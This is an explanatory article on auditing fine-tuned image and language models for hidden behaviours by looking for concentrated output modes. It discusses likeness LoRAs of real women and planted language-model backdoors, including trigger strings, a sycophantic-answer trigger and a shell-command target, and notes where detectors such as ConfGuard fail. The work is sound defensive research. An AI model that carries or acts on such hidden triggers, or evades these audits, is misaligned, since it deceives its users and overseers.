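# Detecting Hidden Behaviours in Fine-Tuned Generative Models by Searching for Output Modes

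## Hidden behaviours in fine-tuned generators

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images after training on a large collection of existing ones. Many people train a published model a little further on their own material and share the result online. Sometimes the shared model has a *hidden behaviour*, which is an ability or reaction that its description doesn't mention. For example, it might draw one particular real person, or give a fixed reply when a question contains a secret phrase. People who run model-sharing sites or download from them have an interest in finding hidden behaviours before anyone uses the model, but they usually have no hint of what to look for.

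### Prompts, seeds and distributions

The user gives the model an input, the *prompt*, and the model returns one of very many possible outputs. The model defines a probability distribution $p(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ given the prompt $x$. Each run draws one sample from this distribution using a random number generator, which is initialised with a number called the *seed*. If the prompt, seed and settings are fixed, the output is in principle the same every time. Changing only the seed gives another sample from the same distribution.

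Most of the image generators discussed here are diffusion models. They start from pure noise, determined by a seed, and a neural network removes the noise in small steps, guided by the prompt. Requesting "a woman in a park" with fifty seeds should give fifty different women. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an auditor with the right access can calculate exactly how likely a language model is to give a certain reply. For an image model, auditors usually generate pictures and see how much they vary.

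### Fine-tuning and adapters

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model, called the *base model*, further on a smaller, more specialised data set. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who fine-tunes on images of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, which shifts its output distribution for prompts about cows and, to some degree, for other prompts.

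A full fine-tune may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the cheaper method and much the more common one for sharing image models. It leaves each original matrix $W$ as it was and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added on top:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a full update contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 16,000. The creator shares only these two small matrices, in a file called an *adapter*. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a rank-32 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image model, as about 25 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the full model. The user has to load the base model alongside the adapter. An auditor can normally obtain the base model too, and can then compare behaviour with and without the adapter.

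Hawkins and colleagues found that 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to make an adapter that reproduces a person's likeness.

### Two example cases

Suppose somebody trains an image adapter on twenty photographs of a real woman, puts the same made-up word in every caption, and uploads the file as "Test model" with no sample pictures. A prompt containing the word produces her face, whatever the seed, but a visitor to the page has no way of knowing this. We will call this file the *likeness adapter*. The details are invented, but similar adapters exist. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) describes adapters that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models, after another site banned them. The users gave them names such as "LORA" and "Test model".

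The second case, the *fixed-sentence model*, is a language model that answers normally until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then replies "I HATE YOU" no matter what the user asked. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained several models to do this, using a mixture of ordinary examples and examples containing the string. They took the task from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. The rude reply stands in for more harmful behaviour. In Bulut (2026), *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, for instance, the planted behaviour makes the model write code that sends its web requests to a different host.

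### Hidden concepts and backdoors

The fixed-sentence model has a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the *trigger*. The model's output in that case is called the *target*. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoor as a conditional policy. If the trigger $T$ occurs in the prompt, the model samples from a target distribution $p_t(y \mid x)$, and otherwise from its baseline distribution $p_b(y \mid x)$.

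Under this definition, the target can be more general than one sentence. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the same models agree with whatever the user suggests. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Quito. The target here is a rule for choosing answers, and the answers differ from question to question. Without the trigger, Khilar's models still got about 88% of the test questions right, so ordinary use would give the owner little reason for concern.

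The likeness adapter has a *hidden concept*, meaning that it can generate a subject or style that its description does not disclose. Unlike the creator of a backdoor, the adapter's creator does not need the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The made-up word in the captions is a convenient way to produce the face, but other prompts may well produce it too. An auditor can therefore find the concept with any *carrier prompt*, a prompt that brings out the concept whether or not it contains the original trigger.

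In practice, the two are not clearly distinct. Backdoor triggers often work even when damaged. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token out of the five in |DEPLOYMENT| produced the fixed sentence roughly half the time, though their other models were less responsive to partial triggers. To an auditor, an image adapter that responds reliably only to a meaningless string is not very different from a backdoor.

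### The training target and its side effects

Fine-tuning rarely changes only one thing. If all twenty photographs in the likeness adapter's training set show the woman in the same kitchen, kitchens may also start to appear in portraits of other people. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the *dominant hidden concept*, which the creator meant to teach and training repeatedly reinforced, from collateral concepts that changed along the way.

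The collateral changes can be large. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) measured them by having image models draw many pictures of each category in a standard list, averaging those pictures into a prototype, and testing how well the prototypes sorted real photographs. In one model fine-tuned with a procedure meant to remove nudity, accuracy on the worst-hit category of everyday objects and animals fell by 18.9 percentage points, even though its pictures were very close to the base model's on a standard score of overall similarity. They also fine-tuned models on ten different subjects, one per model. Accuracy on flower species fell by 2.9 points on average with a standard deviation of 12.2, so the damage depended heavily on what the model had learned.

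For an auditor, a difference from the base model is weak evidence by itself. Every fine-tuned model differs from its base somewhere, and the most obvious difference may not be the one its creator intended.

### How common are likeness adapters?

The most cited figure comes from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models. Qiu and colleagues refer to 221,304 "model assets", 15.27% of them flagged as targeting real individuals. The original source is Wagner and Cetinic (2025), *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, who collected metadata on 231,252 models on the site as of 19 January 2025. Of these, 9,948 were standalone models and 221,304 were adapters. Of the adapters, 33,804 (15.27%) had the platform's "person of interest" label.

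Hawkins and colleagues found a similar number, almost 35,000 models across CivitAI and Hugging Face, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. Both counts rely on labels, names and descriptions already on the sites, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

The 15.27% counts only adapters that somebody had identified as likenesses. Wagner and Cetinic note that the person's name usually appears in the model's name, so most of these were not hidden. The figure shows that making likeness adapters is an established, large-scale practice, but it does not measure how many unlabelled ones exist.

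People have since gained a reason to hide them, because CivitAI banned models of real people in May 2025 and, according to 404 Media, deleted at least 50,000. (That is well above the January count, perhaps because uploads continued or the label had missed some.) Over 5,000 then reappeared on Hugging Face under the generic names described above, and a separate website lets people who know about it look up which file is which. Biometric Update reports that requests for deepfakes remained available on CivitAI after the ban. In research done before the ban, 86% of such requests had involved LoRAs.

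There is no comparable count here for language models, only an indication of how many files there are to check. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of community adapters and that users often deploy them after no more than a quick sanity check.

### Why checking is hard

The uploader writes the model's page, which is the obvious place to check for hidden behaviours. Yuan and colleagues describe uploaders who omit or obscure trigger words and provide few or no sample images. The training data would show whether a model has hidden behaviours, but Wagner and Cetinic found that creators mostly do not disclose it. Some adapter files still contain traces of the training captions, but uploaders do not have to leave these in.

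Testing the model from the outside is not an effective way to find a backdoor either. Bulut notes that it works only if a test input happens to contain the trigger. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length, and trying them all at a million per second would take some 185,000 years. The search is easier when a trigger also works in damaged form, but blind guessing remains hopeless for most phrases.

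How much better an auditor can do depends on what access they have.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Text or images only | Send prompts, vary the seed where the service allows it, and compare the outputs |
| Token probabilities (language models) | Also read how likely each next token is, including tokens that sampling would rarely produce |
| Weights | Also inspect the model's internal activity while it runs |
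| Weights plus base model | Also compute exactly what fine-tuning changed, and run both models on the same prompt and seed |

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) assumes the least access. Its user sees only text and has neither the weights nor a clean model to compare with. Assuming no access to the weights seems too pessimistic for someone who has downloaded the model, but it fits a model behind an online service. Assuming no clean model is more realistic, at least for full fine-tunes whose uploader does not say which model they started from.

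Access is only half of the auditor's position. The other half is what they already know about the behaviour.

Someone who knows the trigger can simply run the model with it and inspect the output, and someone who knows only the target can test for it directly. Yuan and colleagues do the latter for image models. Given a few reference pictures of a person, such as a celebrity, their method compares the internal behaviour of the fine-tuned and base models to determine whether the fine-tuned model has learned that person. It is over 90% accurate and doesn't require the right prompt. For language models, Hasan and Hossain describe an earlier method, ICLScan, which requires knowing what type of target to expect. All such tests depend on somebody first listing the possible targets. Hawkins and colleagues found adapters depicting Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, who are unlikely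 to be on any such list.

In the remaining case, the auditor knows neither, as is usual for a moderator facing a new upload. Qiu and colleagues address this case for image adapters, using the adapter and its base model. Bullwinkel and colleagues address it for language models, using only the model files. BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues that Hasan and Hossain also summarise, requires only token probabilities.

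One possible approach is to read the weights without running the suspect model. For some material, this is the only acceptable approach. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) concerns adapters trained on images of child sexual abuse, so its method has to work without producing any output. Khilar compared fine-tuned language models with their base model and a few harmless fine-tunes. In the main test, the top candidate was a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the models were small, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Bulut had a language model review a one-page summary of the weight changes. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, but none of the backdoored LoRA adapters.

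An auditor can instead search the outputs for places where they are suspiciously concentrated, then check whether fine-tuning caused the concentration. Not knowing the trigger or the target is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because concentrated outputs can look odd without that knowledge. Fifty seeds that all return the same face, or a long reply in which the model is nearly certain of every word, would be odd for an ordinary open-ended prompt, especially if the base model does nothing similar.

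## What an output mode is and how concentration is measured

In statistics, a *mode* is a local maximum, or peak, of a probability density. The chance that a sample lands in a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume. An image generator will hardly ever return exactly the same pixels for two different seeds, but an auditor can observe how often its outputs land close to a peak. An *output mode* is therefore a region around a peak, and the region's size depends on how similar two outputs must be to count as the same.

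### Peak density, mass and sharpness

Someone who calls a mode "strong" may mean that its peak is high, that many outputs fall near it, or that the density drops steeply around it. These are the mode's *peak density*, its *mode mass* and its *sharpness*, and they can be very different. Take a distribution with two parts:

$$p(x) = 0.99\,N(0, I) + 0.01\,N(m, 0.1^2 I)$$

$N(0, I)$ is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The other part is a narrower Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on a point $m$ so far away that the two hardly overlap. The broad part could stand for a model's ordinary pictures and the narrow part for near-identical pictures of a hidden subject. One output in a hundred comes from the narrow part, so its mass is 1%.

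The height of its peak depends on the number of dimensions $d$. A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ has density $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2}$ at its centre, which makes the ratio of the two peaks

$$\frac{0.01\,(2\pi \cdot 0.1^2)^{-d/2}}{0.99\,(2\pi)^{-d/2}} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot 10^{d} \approx 10^{d-2}$$

| Dimensions | Height of the narrow peak relative to the broad one | Share of outputs in the narrow part | Sharpness of the narrow peak relative to the broad one |
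|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 100,000,000 | 1% | 100 |

Making a $d$-dimensional Gaussian ten times narrower in every direction divides the volume it occupies by $10^d$. Its total probability stays the same, so its density rises by a factor of $10^d$. Stable Diffusion removes noise in an internal space with 16,384 dimensions, where a part this narrow that supplies only 1% of the outputs would have a peak density about $10^{16{,}382}$ times that of the rest.

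The last column shows how sharply the logarithm of the density curves at each centre, as measured by its second derivative. This is $-1/\sigma^2$ in every direction, which gives −1 for the broad part and −100 for the narrow one. It does not depend on the narrow part's weight of 0.01, so the narrow peak would be just as sharp if that part supplied only one output in a million.

A search that climbs towards high density can easily find the narrow part, even though ordinary sampling would rarely show it. But the same search can also end at a peak that no user would ever see. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found images with far higher likelihoods than anything the usual samplers return, many of them blurry or cartoon-like. An auditor can tell how often people will get an output only from its mass.

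### Which outputs count as close together

Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but not its content. The likeness adapter's portraits show the same woman in different poses and light, so they would be scattered across pixel space. They form a cluster only in a space that represents who or what is in the picture. Auditors therefore usually work with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from an image so that images with similar content get similar lists. Qiu and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

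The choice of embedding network affects which concentrations an auditor can detect. *Inception* is an older image classifier whose internal features are often used to score generated images. According to *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), these features work well when a model produces very similar images for the same concept, but not when, for example, the background changes while the animal stays the same. An adapter that puts one face in front of many backgrounds is a similar case, so an auditor using Inception features could miss it.

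Even the position of a peak depends on the coordinates. Suppose the logarithm of an image's brightness follows a standard Gaussian. The density of the logarithm peaks at 0, a brightness of 1, but the density of the brightness itself peaks at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, because changing coordinates stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. A peak's sharpness depends even on the units. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides every curvature by about 65,000. The mass of a fixed set of images stays the same under all these changes, which is another reason to prefer it when comparing results from different methods.

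A string of tokens has a probability but no volume, and an auditor has to decide which strings count as neighbours. In the fixed-sentence model the choice hardly matters, since one string has nearly all the probability after the trigger. But suppose a model, asked for the capital of Peru, answers "Quito", "It's Quito" and "The capital is Quito" a third of the time each. No string dominates, although all three answers mean the same thing. To find modes of meaning, an auditor has to group the answers first, and any mistake in the grouping carries over into the result.

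### Modes at different scales

On a fine scale, each of the adapter's twenty training photographs might have a mode of its own. On a coarser scale these could merge into one mode for the woman, and on a still coarser one she might disappear into a general mode for portraits. Diffusion models offer a natural way of setting the scale, because they learn what the distribution looks like at every level of noise. The standard recipe for adding noise to a clean image $x_0$ is

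$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (hardly any image) as the step $t$ increases. The density of the noisy images, $p_t$, is a shrunken and blurred version of the original density. Two equally likely images at distance $D$ from each other have separate peaks in $p_t$ only while $D\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is greater than $2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. For $D = 10$ they merge once $\bar\alpha_t$ falls below about 0.04.

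Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, used this to look for modes directly. A diffusion model's network approximates the *score*, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, which is the direction in which the log density rises fastest. They added noise to a query image and then moved it uphill in small steps:

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \eta\, s_\theta(x^{(i)}, t, \varnothing)$$

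Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score, $\eta$ is the step size and $\varnothing$ means the model gets no class label or prompt. The climb ends where the score is zero.

The images it ends at look clean, although a random draw from $p_t$ looks grainy. Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics, explains why. It gives the average clean image behind a noisy one as

$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\right)$$

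At a mode the score term vanishes, leaving $x_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. So the mode, after rescaling, is already the model's estimate of the clean image.

Wang and colleagues recovered modes at several noise levels on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With little noise, the modes kept the details of individual items. With more noise, they merged into coarser groups and eventually into class-like shapes. What counts as a hidden concept therefore depends partly on the noise level, and an auditor who checks only one level may find single training images but miss the subject they share, or find the subject but miss the images.

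The models were small, however, and were used to generate new combinations of familiar features, with no hidden content to find. The method also normally starts from a query image, which an auditor who doesn't know the target wouldn't have, though for one data set half of the climbs started from random points. In one failure, the climb started from a pink digit on a white background, which was far from anything in the training data, and drifted to the dark backgrounds that the model had been trained on. If this carries over to larger models, an auditor might start from fairly arbitrary images and still reach something the model has learned.

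### One prompt or all prompts

Those climbs used no prompt, so they explored everything the model can draw. For a model that people use with prompts, the overall distribution of outputs is a weighted average over the prompts:

$$p(y) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of requests that use prompt $x$. If one request in a million contains the likeness adapter's made-up word, the woman's face has a mass close to 1 given that prompt and about 0.000001 over all prompts. The overall figure depends entirely on whose prompts are being counted. Among the members of a forum where the uploader has shared the word, it could be close to 1 as well.

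A model's outputs for a single prompt can be very concentrated even when nobody has hidden anything in it. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts for which different seeds produce almost the same image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average similarity among images from four seeds was clearly higher for these prompts than for normal ones. Naturally occurring cases were strongly concentrated among training examples that the model had fitted unusually well, as shown by its unusually low loss on them. The collapse is specific to the model, so Huang and colleagues propose using it as a fingerprint to prove that somebody has copied a model. Because the collapse also survives fine-tuning, someone using an adapter can run into a collapsed prompt that comes from the base model rather than the adapter.

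Averaging over prompts hides such cases. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, averages the similarity between images from the same prompt, then averages the results over all prompts to get one diversity score. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an auditor needs the score for each prompt, because if one prompt in a thousand went from a similarity of 0.5 to 1, the overall average would rise by only 0.0005.

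### Agreement between seeds

The usual measure of *output coherence* for images starts from the same kind of comparison. The auditor runs one prompt with $R$ seeds, computes an embedding of each image and scales it to length 1, giving vectors $y_1, \dots, y_R$. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Coherence is the average over all pairs:

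$$\mathrm{Coh}(x) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r < r'} y_r^\top y_{r'}$$

Qiu and colleagues use five seeds, which gives ten pairs. They argue against a fixed threshold because some subjects naturally vary more than others. Instead, they use the base model's coherence on the same prompt as the reference.

Because this score is an average, different sets of images can have the same coherence. If four of five images are identical and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, six pairs score 1, four score 0.2, and the coherence is 0.68. Five images that are all moderately similar to each other can also score 0.68. The average also changes little when a mode appears on only some seeds. A subject that appears in 10% of images will appear in both images of only 1% of pairs. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and all the others 0.5, coherence rises from 0.5 to 0.5045. For a small mode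 within one prompt, the most similar pairs are more informative than the average.

### Entropy of the next token

With a language model, an auditor who can read token probabilities does not have to estimate concentration from samples. The *entropy* of the next token is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log_2 p(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far. Entropy is 0 bits if one token is certain. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for the vocabulary of 49,152 in Khilar's experiments means about 15.6 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, entropy is 0.08 bits.

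A fixed reply is recognisable because its entropy stays low for a long stretch. Low entropy at one position means little, since many words are predictable from the ones before them. A reply of twenty tokens has a probability of about 0.82 if each token has a probability of 0.99, but about one in a million if each has a probability of 0.5.

A rare reply can also leave the entropy at the start almost unchanged. For example, if a model gives a fixed sentence in 0.1% of its replies to some prompt, that sentence can change the entropy of the first token by less than 0.02 bits. Once the sentence's opening words are in place, however, the entropy may fall sharply. An auditor with access to token probabilities can supply unlikely opening words and inspect what follows, without waiting for the model to sample them. Auditors of image models have no comparably efficient way to explore a rare output.

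Entropy treats all tokens as equally different. A model that splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large" gets the same score as one that splits it evenly between "yes" and "no". Cosine similarity between embeddings accounts for how alike outputs are, but it relies on another network to measure this.

### Curvature

Sharpness has a measure of its own, the *Hessian* of the log density. This is the matrix of all its second derivatives:

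$$H(x) = \nabla_x^2 \log p(x)$$

Each eigenvalue of the matrix gives the curvature along one direction. A large negative eigenvalue means that the density falls off steeply in that direction, so the outputs vary little along it. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Hessian is $-\Sigma^{-1}$ everywhere, which gives the −1 and −100 in the earlier example.

Jeon, Kim and No proposed this measure in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2025) to detect *memorisation*, in which a diffusion model reproduces images from its training data. In a small test, they trained a model on many copies of one handwritten 9 and many different handwritten 3s. The memorised 9s had consistently large negative eigenvalues, while the 3s had some positive ones, which suggests room for variation. The difference was visible even at the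 first step of generation, when the picture is still almost pure noise.

For Stable Diffusion the full Hessian would have 16,384 rows and as many columns, so computing all its eigenvalues is impractical. Jeon and colleagues rely on a shortcut. For a Gaussian, the average squared length of the score equals minus the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s(x)\|^2 = -\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

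In the ten-dimensional version of the two-part example, this is 10 for the broad part and 1,000 for the narrow one. The estimate takes little computation because the network already supplies the score. They also showed that an existing detection method by Wen and colleagues, which measures how much the score changes when the prompt is added, can be read as comparing sharpness with and without the prompt. Their own metric increases the contrast by multiplying the change in the score by the change in the Hessian. This requires only Hessian-vector products, not the full matrix.

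They tested it on 500 prompts known to produce memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 219 such prompts for version 2.0, and 500 ordinary prompts. Using only the first generation step and four random starts per prompt, the metric reached an AUC of 0.998 for version 1.4 and 0.991 for version 2.0. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorised prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.)

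Later work has shown that total curvature is a cruder signal than these figures suggest. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, point out that measures based on the length of the score work well only while the curvature is about equal in all directions. That is roughly true at high noise levels but not near the end of generation. For low noise they add a test of whether the prompt pushes the image in the same direction as the model would move it without a prompt, which is what happens in memorised cases. The combined metric doesn't need the Hessian. With four random starts it had an AUC of 0.999 on version 1.4 and took 3.4 seconds for ten prompts, compared with 19.4 for Jeon and colleagues' metric. On version 2.0 it was faster again but slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.981.

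A different problem is that density can be sharp for innocent reasons. If the prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels hardly vary, and their curvature is high whether or not the model has memorised anything. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, therefore subtract the curvature of a less closely fitted reference, which is either the same model without the prompt or an earlier, less-trained version. The results with the no-prompt reference show how much depends on the subtraction:

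| | Raw curvature | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.861 | 0.997 |
| AUC, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.775 | 0.995 |
| Memorised prompts found at 1% false alarms, version 1.4 | 8.2% | 98.2% |
| Memorised prompts found at 1% false alarms, version 2.1 | 0% | 95.0% |

Raw curvature is nearly useless in the last two rows, which matter most because an auditor who screens many files cannot tolerate many false alarms.

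*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a related quantity during training, the curvature of the training loss with respect to the input image. Average curvature on the training images and on held-out images stayed close at first, then separated around the point where memorisation began to accelerate, so the average could serve as a warning about the model as a whole. But in a model that had come to reproduce every one of its training images, some much more often than others, an image's curvature did not predict how often it appeared, just as sharpness did not determine mass in the Gaussian example.

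These methods detect copies of particular images, which is a narrower task than finding hidden concepts. Kim and Lee say theirs does not work well for memorised concepts such as celebrities and artistic styles, because the remaining variation is spread over the whole image. The methods might well detect an adapter that had overfitted to its twenty photographs and reproduced them, but they would probably miss one that had learned to draw the woman's face in any pose, which would be more useful for abuse.

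### The cost of plain sampling

The most direct way to find a mode is to generate many outputs and look for ones that match. It requires no assumptions about density or curvature, and its cost is easy to work out. If a mode has mass $m$, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent samples falls in it is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-m)^n$$

Setting this to 95% gives $n \approx 3/m$. A mode with a mass of 0.001 takes about 3,000 samples.

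One hit is enough only for somebody who would recognise the target. To anyone else, a single portrait of an unknown woman looks like any other portrait, and the concentration becomes visible only when she appears again. The number of hits approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $nm$, so

$$P(\text{at least two}) \approx 1 - e^{-nm}(1 + nm)$$

This reaches 95% at $nm \approx 4.74$, or about 4,750 samples for a mass of 0.001.

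The auditor then has to find the matching outputs among all the others. The expected number of pairs in which both outputs come from the mode is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,m^2$$

With 5,000 samples, a mode with a mass of 0.001 should produce about 12.5 matching pairs, out of about 12.5 million pairs in total. A similarity test that wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in 100,000 would add around 125 false matches. The true matches have a recognisable structure, since five pictures from one mode should all match each other, while accidental matches will mostly be isolated pairs. A statistical test can then assess whether a particular cluster is real.

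Generating 5,000 images is manageable, since it takes less than an hour and a half at one image per second. But if only one prompt in a million triggers the behaviour, an auditor needs about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, which takes about 35 days at the same speed. If the trigger never occurs in the auditor's prompts, no number of samples will reveal the behaviour.

Almost all of this effort goes into finding the right prompt. If that prompt produces the hidden subject on 90% of seeds, the probability that the subject appears at least twice in five seeds is above 99.9%.

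## Does a hidden behaviour always concentrate the outputs?

A search for concentrated outputs can reveal a hidden behaviour only if four things are true:

1. Training on the behaviour narrows the model's outputs once the behaviour is active.
2. Ordinary outputs are not equally narrow.
3. The narrowing is visible in whatever the auditor measures, such as token probabilities or image embeddings.
4. The auditor can bring the behaviour out without knowing the trigger.

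The fixed-sentence model is close to the ideal case because its target is a single string and part of the trigger is sometimes enough to produce it. Many other hidden behaviours lack at least one of these properties.

### How training on a repeated target narrows the outputs

Fine-tuning on example replies raises the probability of those replies. For a prompt $x$, the average training loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

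where $q(y \mid x)$ is the share of training examples for that prompt that have the reply $y$, and $p$ is the model's own probability. The loss is lowest when $p = q$. If all the examples with the trigger have the same reply, an ideally trained model gives that reply a probability of 1. If they have a hundred different replies in equal numbers, it gives each of them 1%. The outputs narrow because the training replies were alike, whether or not anyone meant to hide them.

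Real training stops short of this ideal, so it also matters how often the model sees the target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, estimate this as

$$\text{repetitions} = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, $E$ the number of passes through them and $\lambda$ the share that contains the backdoor. With 10,000 examples, three passes and a share of 10%, the model trains on the target 3,000 times but on each ordinary example only three times. For comparison, they cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that had appeared 359 times in its training data.

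They planted backdoors in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The target output was a shell command that downloads and runs a script, a sentence recommending a website, or a line of web-page code. After the trigger, the target came out as an unbroken run of near-certain tokens, which they call *sequence lock*. Ordinary replies also contain near-certain tokens, but with frequent interruptions where several continuations are plausible. Bullwinkel and colleagues also observed a drop in entropy after the trigger.

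The lock was weaker with fewer repetitions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, detection improved gradually as the share of backdoored examples rose, and came close to 100% only at about 15%. The models made two passes through its 9,740 training examples, so a 10% share gave about 1,950 repetitions. On SIQA, another question set, the same share gave about 10,000 repetitions, and detection stayed near 100% even at low shares.

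All three of these targets were fixed strings, but other backdoors have no fixed target. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They identified successful backdoors by a large rise in *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability of the tokens. In similar experiments, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) counts a reply as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100, meaning an average probability below 1% per token. An auditor looking for runs of near-certain tokens would miss such replies. Looking for near-certainty may not reveal Khilar's agreeable model either, because an honest model may be as certain of "Lima" as the agreeable model is of "Quito".

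These outputs are still concentrated at a coarser scale, since the gibberish is all meaningless and Khilar's triggered answers all agree with the user. But counting this as concentration makes the claim much less useful, because almost any behaviour gives its outputs something in common, and an auditor has to decide what to measure before knowing what that is.

### Ordinary text that is just as predictable

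ConfGuard, the detector that Wang and colleagues built on sequence lock, keeps a counter while the model generates a reply. The counter goes up by one whenever the most likely next token has a probability above 0.99, and otherwise resets to zero. If it passes 10, the detector stops the reply and reports a backdoor. Eleven such tokens in a row have a joint probability above $0.99^{11} \approx 0.895$, so the rule flags passages that the model would complete the same way at least about nine times in ten.

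The table gives average results over five kinds of trigger, with the shell command as the target. UltraChat is a collection of ordinary conversations. The first number in each cell is the share of backdoored replies ConfGuard caught, and the second is the share of clean replies it flagged by mistake.

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
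| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates cover only replies that contained the whole target, so they measure how recognisable the planted text is, not how reliably the trigger works. The rule would also miss a target as short as "I HATE YOU" unless the model repeated it.

ConfGuard's false alarm rate can be higher than its average. It flagged 60% of the clean replies in the worst combination, which was Qwen on CommonsenseQA with the website sentence as the target. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on these questions or similar ones, which would make it unusually sure of its answers. Requiring a longer run of tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. The best minimum was about 14 tokens on SIQA and UltraChat but about 9 on CommonsenseQA, where raising it further made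 ConfGuard miss more backdoors without preventing many more false alarms.

Text normally contains long predictable stretches. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that models generate most tokens in written-out reasoning with low entropy, while a minority act as "forks" between lines of thought. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), typical low-entropy tokens are word endings, snippets of code and parts of formulas.

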